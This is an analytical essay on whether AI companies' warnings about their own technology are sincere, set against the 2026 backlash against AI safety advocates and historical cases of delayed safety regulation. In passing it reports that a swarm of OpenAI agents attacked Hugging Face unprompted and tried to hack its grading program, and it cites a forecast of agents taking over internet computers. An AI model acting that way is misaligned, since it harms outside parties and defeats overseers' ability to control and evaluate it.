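On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on Twitter that he was resigning and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His thread had 173 million views by late September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed finding ways to "pace" the development of the most advanced models. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk now endorsed this too.

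The reaction against Coxon and others who warned about AI began almost at once. On 10 September the conservative site Townhall published Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), whose full headline included the words "Just Got a Lot More Complicated" and whose keywords included "AI fearmongering". On social media, people called the warners doomers, woke, or members of a cult. Many of the attacks concerned *effective altruism*, a philanthropic movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI safety. A Pentagon account posted that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. At about the same time Trump, who has also called climate change a hoax, posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

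Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out where all this came from. Tyler Johnston is himself a campaigner for AI oversight, and OpenAI sent his group a subpoena in 2025 during its legal fight with Musk, so he is not a neutral observer. With the help of AI tools, he searched Twitter for keywords, collected over 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine themes. Four of them were:

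- effective altruism is a "doomer cult";
- AI safety belongs to the "woke left";
- METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, deserves criticism;
- existing liability laws can take the place of new regulation.

Posts on every theme jumped right after Coxon's resignation. Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other groups that oppose regulation. Johnston concludes that the activity was largely a messaging campaign by people close to the industry, who accused their opponents of running a campaign of their own.

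Johnston's evidence on who posted is more convincing than his evidence that they planned it together. He chose the accounts because they were spreading the message, so the 10,000 posts cannot show what share of the whole conversation they made up. People reacting separately to the biggest AI story of the month would also be expected to produce a jump in posts, and posts by safety groups must have jumped as well. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as company marketing. The fourth theme on the list, whether ordinary liability law is enough, is something lawyers can reasonably disagree about and not an attack on anyone, so counting it with "doomer cult" makes the campaign look larger than it was.

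The attacks do contain an argument worth answering. Many of the groups that warn about AI share funders, friends and a philosophy, so a dozen reports may represent fewer than a dozen independent opinions. Anthropic's $40 million also comes from a company with a commercial interest in which rules pass. Anyone who worries about the funding effect in tobacco research should ask the same questions here, and Johnston accepts that well-funded groups on his own side deserve scepticism.

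But that is a reason to check the claims, as Kennedy's advisers checked Rachel Carson's, and most of the posts Johnston describes contain no attempt to do so. The argument also doesn't explain Hubinger's reply well. He was publicly agreeing with a man who had just accused his employer of endangering everyone, which a company's hired advocate would not usually do. "Hoax" implies that the people giving the warning don't believe it. More than 1,000 employees had signed a proposal that could slow their own industry. They may be mistaken about the danger, but it is hard to see what most of them would gain by pretending.

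### Counting the tactics

Birhane and colleagues attempted a broader count than Johnston's, which covers a few weeks and one website. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, playing down risks and ignoring existing laws, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The significance of that number depends on how they chose the articles.

They took 25 articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared with one another because the articles concerned capture. For the other 75, they searched Google News for AI policy stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only stories from the news agency Reuters, which they considered the most reliable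 source, with titles containing words such as "regulat", "antitrust" or the name of a large technology company. That left 683 stories. They then read the titles for relevance, narrowed the stories to 181, and drew the final 75 from those.

Two members of the team read each article separately. They marked exactly the same tactics in 21 of the 100 articles, at least one tactic in common in 44, and none in common in 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they settled on a final list, dropping cases where one of them still found the evidence insufficient. Some of the differences were plain mistakes, which discussion can correct. But both readers had helped to build the list of tactics and still agreed on none in about a third of the articles, so another team would probably not arrive at 249.

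The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles that the researchers had shared and in 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Officials moving to or from the industry appeared in 24 per cent of the first set and 5 per cent of the second. The most common argument accompanying the tactics was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of all the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 per cent. Appeals to the national interest, including the race with China, were also among the three most common arguments.

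Birhane and colleagues write that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and their numbers could not measure it. A news story that a company lobbied against a rule does not establish that the regulator gave way, or that the resulting rule served the company instead of the public. Many of the instances concern copyright, privacy or competition law, not warnings about dangerous AI. Eleven of the Reuters stories contained no tactic, but the stories were chosen because they were about regulation, so they cannot show how often companies deal with governments honestly. The list of 27 tactics is more useful than the total because reporters and officials can use it to decide what to look for, including the private meetings that Tran and colleagues could not see.

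## AI companies that warn about their own product

The heads of the leading AI companies have often emphasized the risks of their technology, whereas companies that fight regulation usually play down the risks of theirs. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the "risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, TIME reported. The nearest precedent among the older cases is the cigarette maker Liggett, which admitted in 1997 that smoking causes cancer, more than forty years after the evidence appeared and when many states were already suing the industry.

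In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Amodei said that AI companies that kept quiet about dangers could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and did not say so. He was right about the cigarette makers, but a company can be honest about its product's dangers and still do the same kind of harm. If a cigarette maker had told the truth in 1954 and kept selling, many of its customers would still have died.

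### The letter and the essay

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

On 28 July employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories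 and comments* (2026). The total had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when a congressman endorsed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026).

The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced an early count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google and DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the count used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share may partly reflect who chooses to work there, and it was also safer for its staff to sign a letter that their chief executive had signed.

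On 12 September Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

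He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

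Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

### Four suspicions

Critics have offered several explanations for these warnings, all of which accuse the companies of strategic framing. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, argues that the warnings are a form of publicity, which he calls "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. Newport writes that if the AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people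 to enrich their shareholders.

Newport leaves out a third possibility, that someone believes AI is dangerous but less so with his company involved. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent if a cautious company stays out and 10 per cent if it joins. Joining is then the better choice, although 10 per cent is still terrifying. But if the company's arrival makes its rivals hurry and raises the chance to 14 per cent, it should have stayed out. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the people estimating them may become very rich if the answer is to join. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

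Nicolas Kayser-Bril, of the German group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) that the warnings are meant to distract. Tobacco companies cast doubt on present harm by demanding more research, he writes, while AI companies direct attention to future harm. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind, and an official European paper of 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. That March, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed observed it. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction.

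Kayser-Bril's sequence of events is right, but the AI Act passed in 2024 does not fit his theory well. It still covered AI used in hiring, credit and policing, and added duties for developers of the most capable general models. Talk of catastrophe seems to have brought the companies more rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on hiring and similar uses, which fits his theory better, though companies gave other reasons for wanting the delay, such as cost and unfinished technical standards.

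Critics on both the right and the left accuse companies of wanting rules that shut out rivals. *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that big companies can afford regulatory hurdles that would keep new ones out. In Yandle's terms, this charge makes Amodei both the bootlegger, who profits from a rule, and the Baptist, who supports it on moral grounds. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern AI, has accused Anthropic of using a report on hackers to frighten lawmakers into regulating open models out of existence (Rogelberg, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called that "an outrageous lie", according to The Decoder. The accusers have interests too, since LeCun runs an AI company and Nvidia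 would sell fewer chips if everyone slowed down.

The fourth suspicion is that the companies want to save money. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article for The American Prospect, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending so fast that a slowdown would suit them anyway, and call Amodei's coordination plan a cartel. The plan does resemble one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed. Firms that want to raise prices together face the same problem, and competition law exists to stop them from agreeing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the same law might prevent a pause. An agreement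 to make a dangerous product more slowly looks much like price-fixing to outsiders, which is a good reason for a government to supervise it.

### Alexander's reply, and the survey

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all these stories "clearly false". He has long been close to the people who worry about AI, so he isn't a neutral judge, but much of his evidence is public.

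He argues that company leaders held these views before they had companies. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a debate about the risk from superintelligence, and a 62-page transcript survives. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies working with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now a major donor to the campaign against state AI rules, kept asking how OpenAI would raise money and win.

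Amodei's history, as Alexander documents it, is strong evidence that he did not invent his fears to sell anything. It doesn't show why he says particular things at particular times, because a sincere belief can also be good for business. Alexander documents Amodei's history much more fully than Altman's or Musk's, whose motives many critics trust less.

Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with LeCun, began warning about AI in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked for Google until that year, when he left to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

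For researchers in general, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. He reports that over half of 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The median estimate was lower in the previous round, in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question that used the same words, which 1,321 researchers answered. Their median answer was 5 per cent, so at least half gave 5 per cent or less. The mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

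The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways, and the share of researchers who gave it at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 38 to 51 per cent. The highest share came from a question about people losing control of advanced AI. Alexander's "over half" therefore reflects either a rise in concern by 2024 or the wording that produces the most concern. His "just as concerned" requires a comparison between company researchers and the rest, which his figures don't include. They do support the more modest claim that a large share of AI researchers take the danger seriously without being paid to, which is enough to answer the simplest version of the plot theory.

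These numbers are guesses, though, and they depend on who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines reported the 2023 median as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, although the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. When an audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question, the mean was 50.5 per cent. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

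### What each explanation would lead us to expect

Finally, Alexander argues that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". That depends on the plot, because we would expect different behaviour under each explanation.

| If companies warn in order to | They would give up | They would warn most | On actual bills, they would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise | Nothing that hurts sales | Around launches and share sales | Speak generally and resist binding rules |
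| Distract | Very little | When rules on present harms are close | Resist rules on bias, privacy or copyright |
| Shut out rivals | What they can afford and rivals can't | When rivals are catching up | Support rules that cost small firms most |
| Spend less together | Some growth | When money is short | Ask for permission to agree limits |
| Say what they believe | Something substantial, within what competition allows | When new evidence appears | Support rules that bind themselves |

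Anthropic has given up some control by letting in evaluators, who had begun work by November. Amodei also says that the company has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But Anthropic amended one of its core safety principles as competition grew, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accused it of dropping a "veneer of safety". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

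Individuals such as Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon have made the clearest sacrifices. Coxon probably gave up millions by resigning from Anthropic. Nearly a quarter of the letter's first signers withheld their names, which people rarely do in a publicity campaign. They may have feared that signing would hurt their careers.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Amodei's essay had appeared less than ten weeks earlier. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a letter in which the British politician Darren Jones mentions claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies go public. But the essay also followed the July attack on Hugging Face, so Amodei might have published it in September out of sincere concern or to promote the company. Warnings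 from 2013 and 2017 are harder to explain as marketing.

In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, "given everything happening with safety". If warnings of catastrophe made shares more attractive, he would have had a reason to sell. The money-saving theory explains his decision better, since a company with poor finances might welcome a respectable reason for delay. It fits Anthropic less well, because Karpf reports that the company had just had two profitable quarters. Karpf stresses that Anthropic also stood to benefit from a slowdown because it was leading the race. Amodei wrote that pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which may reassure investors but does not answer Karpf's criticism.

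A company also has a legal reason to warn investors about a danger before a sale, since doing so makes it harder to sue the company later for hiding the danger. Lawsuits over concealment cost the tobacco companies a great deal, so a warning can be both honest and prudent.

The companies differ most over specific laws. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 fifteen months after Altman signed the statement on extinction, while Anthropic eventually gave the bill lukewarm support. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the New York Times against the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, though the ban would have freed his company from many rules. Anthropic also supported SB 53 and has funded campaigning for regulation, while OpenAI's Greg Brockman has funded the other side.

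This record counts against the advertising theory for Anthropic, but less so for OpenAI. It also weakens the simple version of the capture theory, because SB 1047 would have burdened companies like Anthropic far more than start-ups. Developers of open models had more to fear. Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign the July letter in favour of open models and instead called for a crackdown on rivals who copy its models by training on those models' output. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open models.

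By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November he proposed a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would restrict the leading companies first. But Karpf argues that Amodei mainly asks the government to require what Anthropic already does, and that outside evaluators would be too weak to matter. Anthropic advertises starting salaries of around $400,000, so evaluators who earn a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen approving Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed. He adds that bank supervisors work inside banks only because the law requires it.

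Karpf's objection is strongest against the voluntary arrangement, since Anthropic could end it. Amodei's November proposal would make evaluators a legal requirement, which answers part of the criticism but leaves open who chooses and pays them. DuPont faced a similar question over CFCs, when it supported a treaty but resisted limits on its own substitutes. A law under which the government appointed evaluators that Anthropic could not dismiss would likewise test whether Amodei accepts limits on his own company.

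Before the midterm elections, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and dozens of other companies called on governments to pay for defences against AI cyberattacks, but did not ask for rules. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes JB Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen, who replied that a threat serious enough for urgent government action was serious enough for binding rules. His criticism was fair to the companies that had fought such rules, but less fair to those that had supported some.

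### Gaining from a warning that may be true

AI companies benefit from warning about their own product. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list publicity, recruits, investment and influence over rules among the benefits of talking about existential risk. They add that some critics want safety researchers to admit these benefits whether or not the risk is real. In many arguments about motives, people don't separate the benefits from whether the risk is real.

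A company's motive for warning about its own product affects how strong the warning is as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. If a company is three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing the warning should raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. If the company would give the same warning either way, because warnings bring in customers, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. It shouldn't fall below that, because the company's motive isn't evidence that AI is safe, and a critic who wants to show that needs evidence about AI itself.

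In past cases, warnings that someone could profit from were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. DuPont stood to profit from limits on CFCs, and CFCs were destroying ozone. Some doctors and lawyers made money from warnings that breast implants caused immune disease, and those warnings were largely wrong. Researchers settled both disputes by studying the product.

The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence than anything in Amodei's essays, because the victim was another company with no reason to advertise how powerful OpenAI's agents were. It shows that developers can temporarily lose control of their agents, but not that a later swarm could take over the internet, as Amodei forecasts. That forecast depends on how fast the technology improves.

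Some people who want the danger taken seriously think the companies have said too little. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the July letter was "softpedaling" by opening with AI's benefits. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this way about whether it would collapse. Anyone who argues that companies exaggerate the danger has to explain why the people most frightened of AI accuse them of understating it.

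The digital rights group Fight for the Future has long campaigned against AI in surveillance and war, and it trusts AI companies no more than Newport does. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could really trust what "these self-interested billionaires" say, but that people should believe them about the danger. Greer wants strict rules that also deal with harm AI has already done, without damaging open models or entrenching the largest companies. She thinks lawmakers should take their advice from independent experts and the communities most affected, which would give Amodei no special say in how his own company is regulated.

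## Which patterns go with long delays

In the older disputes, binding rules took from about three to nearly fifty years to arrive. The table covers the seven cases, with pesticides and cars in separate rows because those disputes went differently. It counts only safeguards that were binding across the United States, so it leaves out New York City's short-lived ban on leaded petrol and Oregon's early ban on CFC sprays.

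| Dispute | First credible public warning | Internal knowledge | First binding safeguard | Delay in years | Main tactics | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | Ethyl's own researcher privately saw "some hazard" | 1973, limits on lead | 48 | Paying for the research; demanding proof | 1976 court ruling; new cars that needed lead-free petrol |
| Cigarettes | 1950 | Company chemists accepted the cancer link | 1965, label on packs | 15 | Manufactured doubt; preemption | Leaked papers and state lawsuits |
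| DDT | 1962 | Little documented | 1972, ban on most uses | 10 | Personal attacks; forecasts of famine | Government reviews; resistant insects; newer products |
| Car safety | 1965 | Little documented | 1968, seat belts in new cars | 3 | Private detectives | Senate hearings and the 1966 law |
| Supersonic airliner | 1967 | Officials' own panel found the booms intolerable | By 1973, ban on booms over land | 6 at most | Race framing; secrecy | Congress cut the money in 1971 |
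| CFCs | 1974 | DuPont's scientists confirmed the risk in 1986 | 1978, most sprays; 1987, treaty limits on other uses | 4 for sprays, 13 for the rest | Demanding proof; forecasts of lost jobs | Ozone measurements; DuPont's change of side |
| Climate change | 1979 | Exxon's forecasts agreed with academic ones | 2010, limits for new cars | 31 | Doubt; race framing; forecasts that counted only costs | Not over |
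| Breast implants | By 1982 | Makers knew of ruptures and leaks | 1992, restriction on gel implants | About 10 | Doctors and patients as spokespeople | Large studies that found no link to immune disease |

Some of these dates are debatable. Magazines criticised DDT in 1945, which would make its delay 27 years. Doctors were asking for safer cars in the 1950s, and Bommasani and colleagues point out in their report for California that Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, nine years before the federal government required belts. If the weak label of 1965 did not count, cigarettes would move to the top of the table, because Congress did not give regulators real power over them until 2009. But on any reasonable dating, leaded petrol and climate change had long delays and the supersonic airliner had a short one.

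### The same tactics in quick cases and slow ones

In the disputes over DDT, CFCs, the supersonic airliner and climate change, opponents called the people who gave the warnings hysterical, subversive or unqualified. The delays ranged from four to 31 years. General Motors went furthest by having detectives investigate Ralph Nader, and Congress passed a safety law within ten months of his book. The cigarette companies mostly didn't attack their critics personally, and they delayed strong rules longer than anyone. One explanation is that companies mainly attack people who have already reached a large audience, and Congress hears about those people's warnings too.

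Forecasts of ruin also appear in disputes of every length. Opponents of limits on lead predicted trouble for refineries, and DuPont predicted disruption if CFCs were phased out sooner, but neither forecast came true.

Regulators, who have no product to defend, also tend to overestimate what rules will cost. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared agencies' forecasts for 25 rules on pollution and workplace safety with later studies of the actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules, about right for five and too low for two. The researchers could not judge the other six. Some of the excess arose because agencies overestimated how much the rules would reduce pollution or workplace hazards, as they did for nine rules.

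Another reason is that people find cheaper methods once they have to. When officials proposed a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows. But because invention takes time, a rule that turns out cheap after years of protest might have cost much more at the start, as Harrington and colleagues point out. An industry's forecast of ruin can therefore prove wrong even if it was honest.

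### Substitutes, and room to turn around

Cheap substitutes explain the difference in delay between the two uses of CFCs, since spray makers had them and refrigerator makers did not.

Regulation of leaded petrol was slow even though, according to the European Environment Agency, an equally effective alcohol additive was available in 1925 and experts considered it cleaner. A substitute seems to speed up regulation only when the sellers, or the firms they supply, can easily adopt it. The agency's *In conclusion* argues that monopolies in lead, asbestos, CFCs and PCBs (a family of industrial chemicals) prolonged the harm, partly because the products' low prices kept better ones from being developed.

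An industry can also lack a substitute because no rule has given it a reason to develop one. In 1986 no company could make the coolant HFC-134a commercially. Governments then agreed to limit CFCs, which gave manufacturers a reason to develop HFC-134a, and after 1991 it went into most new American car air conditioners.

Tee Guidotti, whom the European Environment Agency quotes on the metal beryllium, suggests that companies lock themselves into defending a product out of "fear, denial and risk of loss". He thinks they need a way to change position, and that courts might have to forgive some past liability to provide one. DuPont could change position because it could sell the replacements and faced few lawsuits. A cigarette maker that admitted the cancer link in 1960 would have given evidence to every smoker who sued. Forgiving liability is hard to defend to victims, but the threat of it probably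 encourages companies to stay silent.

### Harm that people can see and trace

The slowest disputes concerned harms that took decades to appear and had other possible causes. Lung cancer follows decades of smoking. Lead lowered children's test scores by a few points, which poverty can also do. In contrast, the European Environment Agency describes three products on which regulators acted promptly after only four to seven human cases: DES, a hormone drug given to pregnant women; vinyl chloride, used to make plastic; and the pesticide DBCP. The first two caused cancers so rare that coincidence was an unlikely explanation, and DBCP damaged men's sperm.

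This condition separates the slow cases from the quick ones better than any other, but it has exceptions. People could see dead robins long before the DDT ban. In Japan, officials identified a severe disease around Minamata Bay in 1956 and traced it to waste from a chemical factory. The government took no action to stop the pollution, and the company kept using the process that caused it until 1968. According to the European Environment Agency's account, this happened because the government put industrial growth ahead of public health.

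That is the clearest example of delay where government has a stake in a product. Beryllium is another, because many of the people who fell ill from it made nuclear weapons. The supersonic airliner is a counterexample, since the federal government paid for the design but the project ended four years after the campaign against its noise began. Congress could refuse the money, and its members had constituents who would hear the sonic booms.

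Disasters and disclosures often bring a quick reaction. Governments signed a treaty two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, and the FDA restricted breast implants within months of seeing Dow Corning's papers. But some reactions do not last, as with New York City's ban on leaded petrol, and others do not produce a rule. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, the federal Chemical Safety Board urged the government to write a rule after two dust explosions killed 13 workers. Sugar dust then killed 14 people at a refinery in Georgia, and iron dust killed five elsewhere. Almost six years after the board's advice, there was still no rule.

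### Who has the evidence, and who can judge it

Leaded petrol best supports the idea that industry control of data causes delay. Its makers paid for nearly all the research from 1925 until the 1960s, and limits came soon after independent scientists entered the field. Climate change is the strongest counterexample. The National Academy of Sciences published its estimate of warming in 1979, and Exxon's scientists published in journals, yet federal limits came 31 years later.

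Independent reviews have a similar record. Congress required cigarette labels a year after the Surgeon General's report, and regulators banned most CFC sprays two years after the Academy confirmed the theory. But in 1926 the independent committee on leaded petrol found no good grounds for a ban, because it had studied too few people for too short a time. Reviewers can establish what scientists know, but someone still has to bear the cost of acting on it. The European Environment Agency wrote in 2001 that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of information.

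With so few cases, it is hard to test whether preemption goes with long delays. The 1965 cigarette law fits that pattern because it blocked stronger state warnings. Bommasani and colleagues mention a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Oregon was free to act first on CFCs, and the federal ban followed three years later.

### Delay without a campaign

Some delay comes from the ordinary slowness of government. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant workplace rules that the government finished between 1981 and 2010. They took from 15 months to 19 years and averaged 93 months. GAO began counting when the government announced that it was working on a rule, which could be long after the first warning. It left out unfinished rules, such as one on beryllium that staff had begun in 2000.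 Experts and officials blamed added procedures, shifting priorities and the strict standard that courts apply to these rules.

Laws or court orders set deadlines for nine of the 58 rules, and those nine took about 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. The deadlines probably do not explain the whole gap, because Congress may have set them for the easier or more urgent rules, and it excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps. But legislators can write a deadline into a law, which they cannot do with a substitute or a visible disaster.

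Lobbyists who want change usually fail too. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 issues in Washington, chosen at random and followed for four years (Leech and Pfaff). About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

The study does not show that industry money is harmless. A company fighting a new safeguard wins whenever the campaign for it fails, and rich interests may have shaped the existing rules before the study began.

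The 60 per cent figure gives a rough idea of how long a delay must be to need a special explanation. Suppose that campaigners for a safeguard try every four years and fail 60 per cent of the time, regardless of earlier results. After 12 years, about 22 per cent of safeguards (0.6³) would still not be required, so a ten-year delay would be unremarkable. After 48 years, the share would be about one in 460 (0.6¹²), so the delay over leaded petrol looks exceptional. But real attempts are not independent, and among hundreds of hazardous products a few would wait that long by chance, and those are the ones historians write books about.

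Comparing countries gives some control over such accidents, since leaded petrol is much the same everywhere. Japan phased it out in 1980, according to Energy Voice, while Algeria was still selling it in 2021. The LEAD Group, which campaigns against lead, reports that a study by the political scientist Jale Tosun found only two factors significantly associated with a faster phase-out, higher income per person and a larger number of environmental groups. Links to international institutions made no robust difference. The number of groups may partly reflect how free and well organised a country is, but the finding suggests that delay depends on local politics as well as on the product.

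### What eight rows cannot settle

The table has eight rows, too few to cover the 128 ways that seven yes-or-no conditions can combine. Several conditions also occur together. When harm is slow and hard to trace, for example, the maker is more likely to be the only one studying it, so the leaded petrol case cannot show which of the two caused the delay.

All eight disputes are famous, so they don't include warnings that companies quietly accepted within a year. The European Environment Agency's two volumes contain 34 case studies, but only five describe precautionary action, and the agency chose most of the others because someone had missed a warning. Two contributors, Le Menestrel and Rode, found that in virtually every case the industry thought it profitable to carry on. That helps explain why companies resist, but it cannot explain why some delays were short, because it was true of nearly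 every case.

A long delay is not always a mistake, since waiting is the better choice when a warning is false. People disagree about how often that happens. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputes a count of only four false alarms in 88 cases because he thinks it treats some very uncertain risks as real.

### California's use of the history

In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues used several of these cases to advise California on AI. They took three main histories:

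- Tobacco companies hid and distorted evidence, so governments should require companies to disclose what they know about risks.
- Oil companies forecast warming while casting doubt on it in public, so outsiders should check companies' claims.
- The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its weak security became hard to fix, so governments should act while a technology is still taking shape.

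The internet case adds a reason for urgency that is missing from the table, which is that people can come to depend on a technology's original design before its risks are addressed. Security researchers were documenting computer crime by 1976. In 1988 a student released a program meant only to count the machines on the network, and it disabled or disrupted 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Millions of people depended on the internet's original design by the time it became a commercial service.

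Bommasani and colleagues write that history "may rhyme but never repeats precisely", and that they do not assume AI companies share the motives of oil or tobacco companies. They also note that a country can enforce rules on seat belts and pesticides within its own borders, while computing crosses them. People cannot opt out of AI's effects on society the way they can stop smoking.

Their reading of the climate case is less convincing. They think independent assessment could have helped governments act sooner, but governments had the Academy's assessment in 1979. Leaded petrol, which is not among their cases, would have supported the advice better because its makers did hold the evidence. SB 53, which California passed that September, follows much of the advice but omits compulsory outside audits, the part the tobacco and oil cases are supposed to justify.

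### AI on the same conditions

| Condition | AI in late 2026 | Suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | None for the most capable models; a testing or reporting rule needs none | Long delay for limits, short for tests |
| Slow or untraceable harm | Outsiders learned within months that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face; nobody may be able to trace an engineered epidemic to a model | Either |
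| Who holds the data | Developers | Long |
| Independent judge | Scientists can assess the risks, but no American body can rule on them | Long |
| Government stake | The White House treats a lead over China as a national aim | Long |
| Preemption | Two attempts in Congress failed in 2025; the White House is challenging state laws | Short so far |
| Disaster or disclosure | One serious loss of control; few internal papers public | Either |
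| Legal deadline | No federal law, so no deadline | Long |

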